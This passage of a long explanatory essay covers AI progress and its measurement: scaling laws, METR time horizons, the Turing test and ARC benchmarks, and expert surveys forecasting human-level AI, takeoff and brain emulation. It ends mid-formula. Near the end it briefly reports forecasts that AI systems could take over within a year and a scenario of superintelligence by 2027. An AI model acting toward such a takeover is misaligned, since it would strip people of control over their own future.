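Making a model ten times larger reduces the penalty by about 16%, since 10^(−0.076) is about 0.84. The researchers found the same pattern across a far wider range of sizes than GPT-2's four models. Later that year, OpenAI reported similar patterns for images, video and mathematics.

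GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2. The formula predicted a penalty about 30% lower than GPT-2's, but some abilities improved much more suddenly than the average. When OpenAI put a few solved sums in the prompt, versions of GPT-3 with up to 6.7 billion parameters got fewer than 20% of two-digit additions right, while the full model almost never failed. Researchers could use the scaling laws to predict the penalty, but not to predict that arithmetic would appear at this size.

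Larger models therefore fixed the kind of mistake Marcus had made famous. In *My Bet*, Alexander argued in 2022 that this had become a pattern in which critics pointed to a task that supposedly needed true intelligence, a bigger model did it a few months or years later, and the critics moved on to a harder one. Marcus, quoted in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, conceded that between GPT-2 and GPT-3 "the probability of a correct answer has gone up", but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Marcus and Davis (2020) had already written in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about".

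Alexander better predicted what larger models would do, but that does not show he was right about the brain. A model can overcome GPT-2's faults by simulating what a brain produces, without emulating how it works.

Marcus was right that GPT-2 was unreliable, but its failures were poor evidence that researchers should change direction. He was partly right about prediction, because companies no longer train models only to predict text. They also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and let models use tools such as proof checkers, which apply explicit rules as parts of a hybrid system would. However, the models' general knowledge still comes mostly from text, not from the built-in models of the world he had proposed.

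By February 2019 it was reasonable to suspect that GPT-2 mattered, and by mid-2020 the evidence was strong, but most researchers were slow to act on it. *Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay in favor of scaling written soon after GPT-3 appeared, said that simply building larger models was still a deeply unpopular idea. It predicted that few organizations would change their plans, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Even this essay underestimated what would follow, since the leading companies were soon competing to train ever larger models.

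### Language models in late 2026

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes in half its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

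METR had earlier put GPT-2's horizon at about two seconds. This is only loosely comparable with the 27-hour figure because the tasks differ, but going from two seconds to 27 hours takes between 15 and 16 doublings. That averages one doubling about every six months over the 93 months since GPT-2's announcement, and the recent pace is much faster.

ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever assumptions he changed. But the exact horizons are uncertain, because a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual testers, could make each horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

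In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Advancing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than advancing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress since March 2025 more impressive, because all of it came after the easier stretch.

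Reliability is still a weakness, though on much harder tasks than the trophy and cookie examples. In February 2026 METR estimated that the best model could complete tasks that take people 14.5 hours with a 50% success rate, but only tasks of about an hour with an 80% success rate. A company that needs work done correctly nearly every time can therefore only hand over tasks much shorter than 14.5 hours.

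Critics now put more weight on judgement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and warned that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update included more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI claims, said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

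Companies have far less to train on when they try to fix a failure such as a useless test of AI than an arithmetic error such as saying that two trophies and one more make five. Anyone can spot the arithmetic error, but it takes an expert to see that a test is useless, and other experts may disagree.

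## Tests of general intelligence: the 2014 Turing test claim and ARC

Marcus tested GPT-2 with prompts about trophies and cookies, and OpenAI tested it on separate language tasks. Neither method could determine whether a system had general intelligence. The best-known test proposed for that purpose was the Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. In June 2014 a British university announced that a program had passed the test.

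### Eugene Goostman and later Turing tests

The 2014 claim concerned Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. According to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), 30 judges tested five programs at the Royal Society in London. Each judge tested every program once, chatting with the program and a person at the same time for five minutes. Eugene convinced 10 of the 30 judges (33%) that it was human, and the organizers counted anything above 30% as a pass.

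Fooling nine judges would have given the program exactly 30%, so the claim of a historic milestone depended on one judge's opinion. With so few judges, a program that fools anywhere from about 19% to 51% of people could plausibly have got the same result.

The pass mark was also doubtful, because the organizers had turned a forecast into a threshold. Turing had predicted that in about 50 years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. As The Conversation explains, the machine wins Turing's original game only if the questioner is wrong as often as when a human is answering. If judges could not tell a person from a program, they would mistake the program for the person about half the time.

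Many critics objected to the character, and Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reports the complaint that making him a foreign teenager was a way to mask odd replies. Eugene's main developer, Vladimir Veselov, had been open about this, saying that the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he didn't know everything. Veselov also said that the program "simply imitates a human" and was no leap forward for AI, according to RUSSOFT's *Did ‘Eugene Goostman’ Pass the Turing Test?* (2014). Other experts, including a professor at Imperial College London, disputed that it had passed.

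Even a clear pass would have been weak evidence of AGI, because a few minutes of small talk did not require Eugene to learn anything or do an unfamiliar task.

Better programs did not appear for another decade. The Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, reserved its grand prize for a program that passed robustly. Nobody had won it when the contest ended in 2020, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). In 2023 a public online game paired people with either a stranger or a language model. Players talking to a model recognized it only 60% of the time.

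*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a controlled Turing test in which each questioner chatted for five minutes with a person and a program, then chose the one they thought was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a shy young person who used internet slang, questioners chose it 73% of the time, significantly more often than they chose the real people. Without those instructions, they chose it only 36% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple pattern-matching program from 1966, 23% of the time, which makes Eugene's 33% look much less impressive.

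GPT-4.5 passed by Turing's own standard, but it was equally intelligent with and without the character, so the difference between 73% and 36% came from acting. A machine can even do worse on the test by being too capable. Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* notes that Turing imagined the machine making deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because answering every sum instantly and correctly would give it away.

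### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

The computer scientists Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that did not depend on resembling a person. They reviewed dozens of definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one idea, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, expressed this as:

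Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and Υ(π) is the agent's intelligence. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. An environment could be a game of chess, a maze or a series of bets on coin tosses. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth.

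Legg and Hutter chose these weights because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, and because the weights reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers but then gives 58, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

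Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score on Legg and Hutter's measure. It earns plenty of reward at chess, but chess has a tiny weight because it is a fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules, while Deep Blue would need its engineers to reprogram it. AlphaZero's trained players would score badly for the same reason.

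Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can calculate K for every string. If one could, a short program, perhaps only a few thousand bits long, could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. But a string printed by a program that short has a complexity of at most a few thousand bits, which is a contradiction.

Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a large sample of environments and replacing K with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. The C-Test, an existing test of this kind, involves finding the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and people who took it got sensible scores. However, it only tests prediction, and Legg and Hutter thought a proper test should require the agent to act and find things out for itself.

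The choice of environments also remains partly arbitrary, because K depends on the programming language used to describe them. Legg and Hutter say that switching between reasonable languages changes K by only a small constant, but even a ten-bit change in K alters an environment's weight about a thousandfold, and the simplest environments dominate the sum. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the use of Occam's razor in the definition.

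### Chollet's argument and the first ARC

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), an AI researcher then at Google, argued that the field was still measuring skill at tasks, which reveals little about intelligence because developers can reach any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Two chess programs that reached the same standard, one after a thousand games and the other after 44 million, would be rated as equals in a tournament. Under Chollet's definition, the first would be far more intelligent, provided that its designers had not built in more knowledge of chess.

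François Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns limited knowledge and experience into new skills across a range of tasks. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether everything people call intelligence comes down to this, but accepts that it is one manifestation of intelligence, which is enough to justify a test.

Chollet's test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes its 1,000 puzzles, which he designed by hand. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid is a transformed version of the first. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use no language and assume only basic ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Chollet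 kept some of the puzzles secret so that developers could not prepare for them.

In one of the published puzzles, the first grid is three by three, with some cells coloured and the others black. The second is nine by nine, and the solver has to notice that it consists of nine blocks, each the size of the first grid. Each block that matches a coloured cell in the small grid contains a copy of the whole small grid, and the other blocks are black. For example, if only the top-left and centre cells are coloured, the copies appear in the top-left and centre blocks, and the other seven blocks are black. The solver must get all 81 cells right.

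Most people find this easy after two or three examples, but machines were poor at it for years. The winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the secret puzzles, largely by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations. ARC Prize (2024), a foundation that Chollet co-founded to run further contests, reported that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's competition. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power.

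### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with the same format but harder puzzles. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later four teams passed 85%, and the winner scored 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore to learn what the actions do and what counts as winning, then plan a way to win. This is closer to the active testing that Legg and Hutter had wanted. People can solve every game, but that spring OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

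By autumn the best models had almost reached the top of the scale. The scores below come from ARC Prize and Faisal.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, company's setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

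The last two columns differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it saves. OpenAI's setup also keeps the model's earlier reasoning between moves. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With its reasoning retained, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

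According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard setup to compare companies fairly. That is a good reason to rank models by the standard column, but the company's setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a human player does not forget her reasoning after every move.

Chollet's definition is about efficiency, so the number of moves matters as well as the score. Greg Kamradt reports in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model, released in September, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for planning.

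This is strong evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar game quickly, but the action count leaves out everything the model learned in training, which Chollet's definition takes into account as prior knowledge and experience. People also bring years of experience, but they have read far less text and probably haven't practiced on ARC puzzles. Developers have also had strong reasons to optimize for ARC because it is famous. The Decoder describes a program by the company Poetiq that has a language model write code for each ARC puzzle, run it and fix the errors. Poetiq acknowledged that this solver was specialized but said the system behind it was meant for general use.

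Frieder's program, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 while running on limited hardware with no internet access. It did not train on the test games. In each game, it tried short bursts of actions, then recorded the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out. The program learned the games itself, but a person had designed much of its learning method, and the high score came from many separate design choices, including how to compress the language model and how to organize the program's files.

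A system may also give a correct answer with only a weak grasp of the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) revisits ARC-AGI-1 to test whether a system that has solved a puzzle can apply the same rule to closely related ones, as a person who understood the rule could.

### Testing machines on work

An older proposal judges machines by the work they can do. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* recounts that in 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the share they can do measures progress. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a narrower test, in which a machine must walk into any home and make coffee.

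Nobody has run Nilsson's test in full, but *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers part of it. It tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The agents received the same instructions and files as the professionals, and human judges decided whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

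This is rapid progress on a test that is hard to pass with a trick, because each project is different and the client needed a usable product. But the 41.3% figure doesn't measure the share of jobs that AI can do. The index leaves out physical work, and a freelance project has a written brief and a clear end, while an employee may spend months working out what a company needs. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in its company's setup but failed almost four-fifths of the freelance projects.

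In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to combine ten abilities in one score. They used a standard psychological theory that divides human intelligence into broad abilities. The ten include knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, vision and memory, each worth up to 10 points. A system scores 100%, which they count as AGI, if it matches a well-educated adult on all ten.

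GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the totals. Mathematics rose from 4 points to 10 and reasoning from 0 to 7, but both models got 0 for storing new long-term memories. A person who could not form such memories would struggle in most jobs, even if she were very good at mathematics.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a system with no long-term memory and perfect marks for everything else would score 90%, which looks like near success. Whether the system was nearly an AGI would depend on how much its other abilities suffered without memory, and adding up separate scores cannot show this.

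### Has AGI arrived?

In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in the Noema magazine essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the language models of the time, despite many flaws, were already general rather than narrow, because one model could discuss almost any subject and attempt tasks its makers had not planned. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1940s machine that people now recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though later ones were vastly better.

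On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, even GPT-5 falls short of AGI, though it is much stronger than the models Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had in mind. ARC Prize also thinks there is still a gap to measure. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's definition requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026) notes that the ARC results don't settle whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition, and that OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work.

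Much of this dispute is about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a framework by Morris and colleagues that rates the breadth of a system's abilities separately from its performance. The ENIAC argument is mostly about breadth, and the case for AGI on that measure has become very strong, since the leading models now also learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. The models do not qualify if AGI requires doing almost everything as well as a competent adult, because even the best one fails most of the freelance projects.

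People who say that AGI is here often complain that sceptics raise the standard whenever machines meet it. They argue that chess stopped counting as a test of intelligence once machines beat people at it, and that researchers wrote harder tests after machines passed the Turing test and solved ARC's puzzles. The blog post *Beyond the Turing Test* suggests that the question is now whether AI can hold down a job, rather than whether it can think.

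The usual reply is that the old tests measured the wrong thing, and there is good reason to believe this. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a short test can reveal a lot about a person. Machines need not follow this pattern. Legg and Hutter warned in 2007 that a collection of special-purpose programs might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else.

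One way to tell a fair objection from an excuse is to check whether critics raised it before machines succeeded. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) described critics who thought the Turing test relied too much on language and too little on the physical world, nine years before the 2014 claim. Legg and Hutter's point about Deep Blue also came long before AlphaZero. Someone who held these views in 2007 can consistently deny that chess or conversation is enough to show general intelligence.

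The complaint has more force against ARC. Chollet presented the first version as a measure of general fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, and ARC Prize answered each near-perfect score with a harder version. Its definition of AGI allows this, since new tests can cover skills that people learn easily and machines still do not. But a test that gets harder whenever machines improve can only measure progress toward AGI, not establish when machines have reached it.

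ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, could make this worse. Faisal reports that it will require systems to create new ideas. It will be a fair addition if ordinary people can solve its tasks, as they could in earlier versions. Otherwise, it will measure something that most people lack, and failing it would not show that a machine falls short of human intelligence.

Nilsson's employment test is slow and expensive to run, and nobody has agreed on exactly which jobs to include. But it has not changed since 2005, so sceptics cannot be accused of inventing it after seeing what language models could do.

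## What experts forecast in the 2010s and how it turned out

The main surveys of AI researchers in the 2010s defined human-level AI much as Nilsson's employment test does, by the jobs machines can do. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They sent the question to 549 people in late 2012 and early 2013, and 170 replied. The dates below are medians.

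| Group | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI (43) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences (72) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association (26) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The most-cited AI authors (29) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The mean date for a 50% chance was 2081, four decades after the median, because a few people gave very distant years. Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and that the AGI researchers, who had the most reason to be optimistic, were the most likely to reply. Walsh surveyed a wider range of specialists and got median dates of 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists.

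Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most, letting people choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from neuroscience with 42% each. Artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. The systems that later showed the widest range of abilities combined those last three, though each had been chosen by fewer than half of respondents. WBE was chosen by 29% overall, including 46% of the AGI researchers but none of the most-cited authors.

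Older polls show that researchers as a group were not always overconfident, although the best-remembered predictions were. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Müller and Bostrom reproduce, 17% expected machines to reach adult human intelligence in about 20 years, and 25% thought it would take more than 50. At a conference in 2006, 41% of 123 people said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years.

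### One question, two dates

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, reports a survey of everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. The survey's definition of "high-level machine intelligence" was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance of this within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061.

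The team asked some of the respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 122 years away, 77 years later than the date for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should have been no later than the date for tasks.

Smaller changes in wording also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and the others gave a probability for a fixed year, such as 2026. Both answers describe the same belief, but people who were given fixed years made later forecasts. When the team repeated the survey in 2023, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away with one version of the question and 34 with the other.

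Analysts also have to choose how to combine the answers, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Each person gave only three points, so the analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Suppose one person is certain that AI will reach human level within 20 years and another is certain that it will take more than 100. Their average probability stays at 50% from year 20 to year 100, so it gives no clear date for a 50% chance.

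The researchers who replied in 2016 also disagreed widely. Those with first degrees from Asia expected a 50% chance of human-level AI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with first degrees from North America. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference, which suggests that knowing more about AI did not help people agree on the date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that optimists about the field may be more likely to take part in such surveys. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this bias by not mentioning the survey's subject in their invitation.

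Errors this large make a date such as 2061 a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive. Changes between surveys that use the same wording are more informative, because the wording should bias the answers in the same direction each time.

| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
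| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The last two rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Their 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, more than any earlier survey of AI researchers. The first date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-3 was released in that period. It then moved by 13 years in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

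Another team surveyed researchers in late 2019, several months after GPT-2 was announced. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that they gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, almost the same date as in 2016. Among people who answered both times, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Researchers therefore ended the decade with no sign of having noticed that human-level AI might be getting closer.

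### Milestones that came early, on time and late

None of the 50% dates for high-level machine intelligence has passed. The best model still fails most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so machines cannot yet do every task better than people. High-level machine intelligence had not arrived by 2025, which is consistent with the forecast of a 10% chance by then. But the 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, and some of these can be scored.

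| Milestone | 50% date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | About on time: the program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Early: DeepMind's Agent57 passed the usual human scores on all 57 standard games in 2020 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Early: chatbots could do this by 2023 |
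| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | More than 20 years early |
| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2059 | More than 30 years early, with one qualification |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Late: still ahead in October 2023 |
| Beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 2023 | Late: still ahead in October 2023 |

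The theorem milestone required AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, but AI's best-known successes have been with problems that people had already posed. Otherwise, AI was fairly clearly ahead of the forecasts on intellectual work with checkable answers, and behind them on handling objects and learning from very little practice.

Just before the fastest progress began, researchers expected most individual milestones later than they had in 2016. The 2023 survey found this for 15 of the 18 milestones it could compare. Some of this shift was unavoidable, since a milestone expected in 2022 has to move later if nobody has reached it by then.

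The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. Todd says that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict such progress, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

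Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, scored predictions from the previous 18 months. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting political events) underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

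Todd included his own mistaken forecasts. In August 2025 he joined *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a project that surveys experts every month, and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast that AI would score 23% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2026, but it had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

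More recent forecasts had the same problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, participants predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The longest were 1.5 hours when they answered, and their median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours. Todd says that AI passed 3 hours in April.

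He gives two reasons for his early errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misread low scores. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives a forecast of 10% three years later, while doubling it every year gives 32%.

Todd's review covers a short period and relies heavily on benchmarks in mathematics and programming, where AI has advanced fastest. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by late 2026. He gives strong evidence that people underestimated what AI would be able to do, but it doesn't show that they underestimated how quickly AI would change the economy.

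### Forecasts of takeoff

In a 1965 forecast about self-improving machines, Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Later forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI would improve itself far beyond human level, are much harder to score because most have no starting date.

Müller and Bostrom asked people to assume that human-level AI existed and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years after that. The median answers were 10% and 75%. For the 30-year period, the median was 90% among AGI researchers and 50% among the most-cited authors. These forecasts can be checked only if human-level AI arrives, and if it arrives in 2040, the 30-year forecast can't be checked until 2070.

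In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked survey respondents about the argument that AI that did nearly all research and development would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Half thought the argument less likely than not to be broadly correct, and 29% thought it likely. The median answer was "even chance", as it was in 2022 and 2023.

They also asked when machines would be able to do all of an AI researcher's job, which is a reasonable proxy for the start of seed AI. Respondents educated in Europe gave this a 50% chance of happening within 80 years, compared with 109 years for those educated in Asia and 124 for those educated in North America. These forecasts now look far too late, since Anthropic estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. But the job is not fully automated, so the forecasts have not strictly failed.

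*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, is unusual because it gives a timetable. In it, AI takes over all coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on the scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted (*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At 65%, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, though they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it. They were grading their own work, but Todd also counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

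All of this concerns the lead-up to takeoff, and takeoff itself is not yet due. Other people have since made predictions that will be easy to check. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

### Forecasts of brain emulation

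People who hoped to copy brains mostly expected success too soon. Markram predicted in 2009 that a human brain could be simulated within ten years, but this had not happened by 2019. Dalrymple's worm simulation was still unfinished in 2020. At the 2006 conference, 18% of those who answered a question about simulating human thought said that scientists already understood the brain's basic operations well enough to do it, or would within ten years.

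Sandberg and Bostrom were more careful in 2008. They concluded that if modeling ion channels and membrane voltages captured enough detail, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. They also projected that by 2019 a million-dollar supercomputer could simulate a human brain using simple spiking neurons. This was too optimistic, since Feng's later human-scale simulation needed thousands of graphics processors, costing far more than a million dollars, and still ran much slower than a brain.

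Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced the single estimate with 100,000 random scenarios. Each scenario drew a required level of detail, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future path for computing costs, and dates for success in scanning and neuroscience. Emulation arrived when the slowest of the three requirements did:

arrival date = the latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

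For example, if scanning was ready in 2035, hardware in 2050 and neuroscience in 2060, the scenario dated emulation to 2060. Among the scenarios in which emulation arrived, half had it by 2064, a quarter by 2053 and 2.4% before 2040. Hardware was the last to be ready in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Sandberg acknowledged that the result was mostly his own guesses combined. It also depended heavily on which data on past computing costs he used. With an older dataset, the chance of success before 2040 rose from 2.4% to 10%, and the share of scenarios in which computers never became good enough rose from 20% to 51%. The economist Robin Hanson objected on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that this version assumed computing costs would soon stop falling.

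It is too early to judge Sandberg's predicted dates, but the model probably gave too much weight to hardware. Cheap computers are powerful enough to run an emulation of the worm's nervous system, but researchers still cannot build one because they lack measurements of what its neurons do. Hardware would also limit a detailed model of the human brain.

In 2026, the Allen Institute estimated that a human brain would take a few decades, about as long as Sandberg and Bostrom had expected in 2008. The expected order of events has changed more. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 specialists in early 2025 about computers capable of subjective experience. The participants thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of it in principle, but expected machine learning to produce the first such computers. People who take the subject seriously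 were probably overrepresented, but this would not obviously favour either method.

Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* was written by someone who began working on emulation mainly in the hope of making advanced AI safer, but who has become less sure that it would because AI is developing so quickly.

### What the lack of success by 2019 was worth as evidence

A simple way to forecast from past failure is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats every year as having the same unknown chance of success and considers all values of that chance equally likely at the start. After n years without success, the probability of success within the next m years is:

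m / (n + m + 1)

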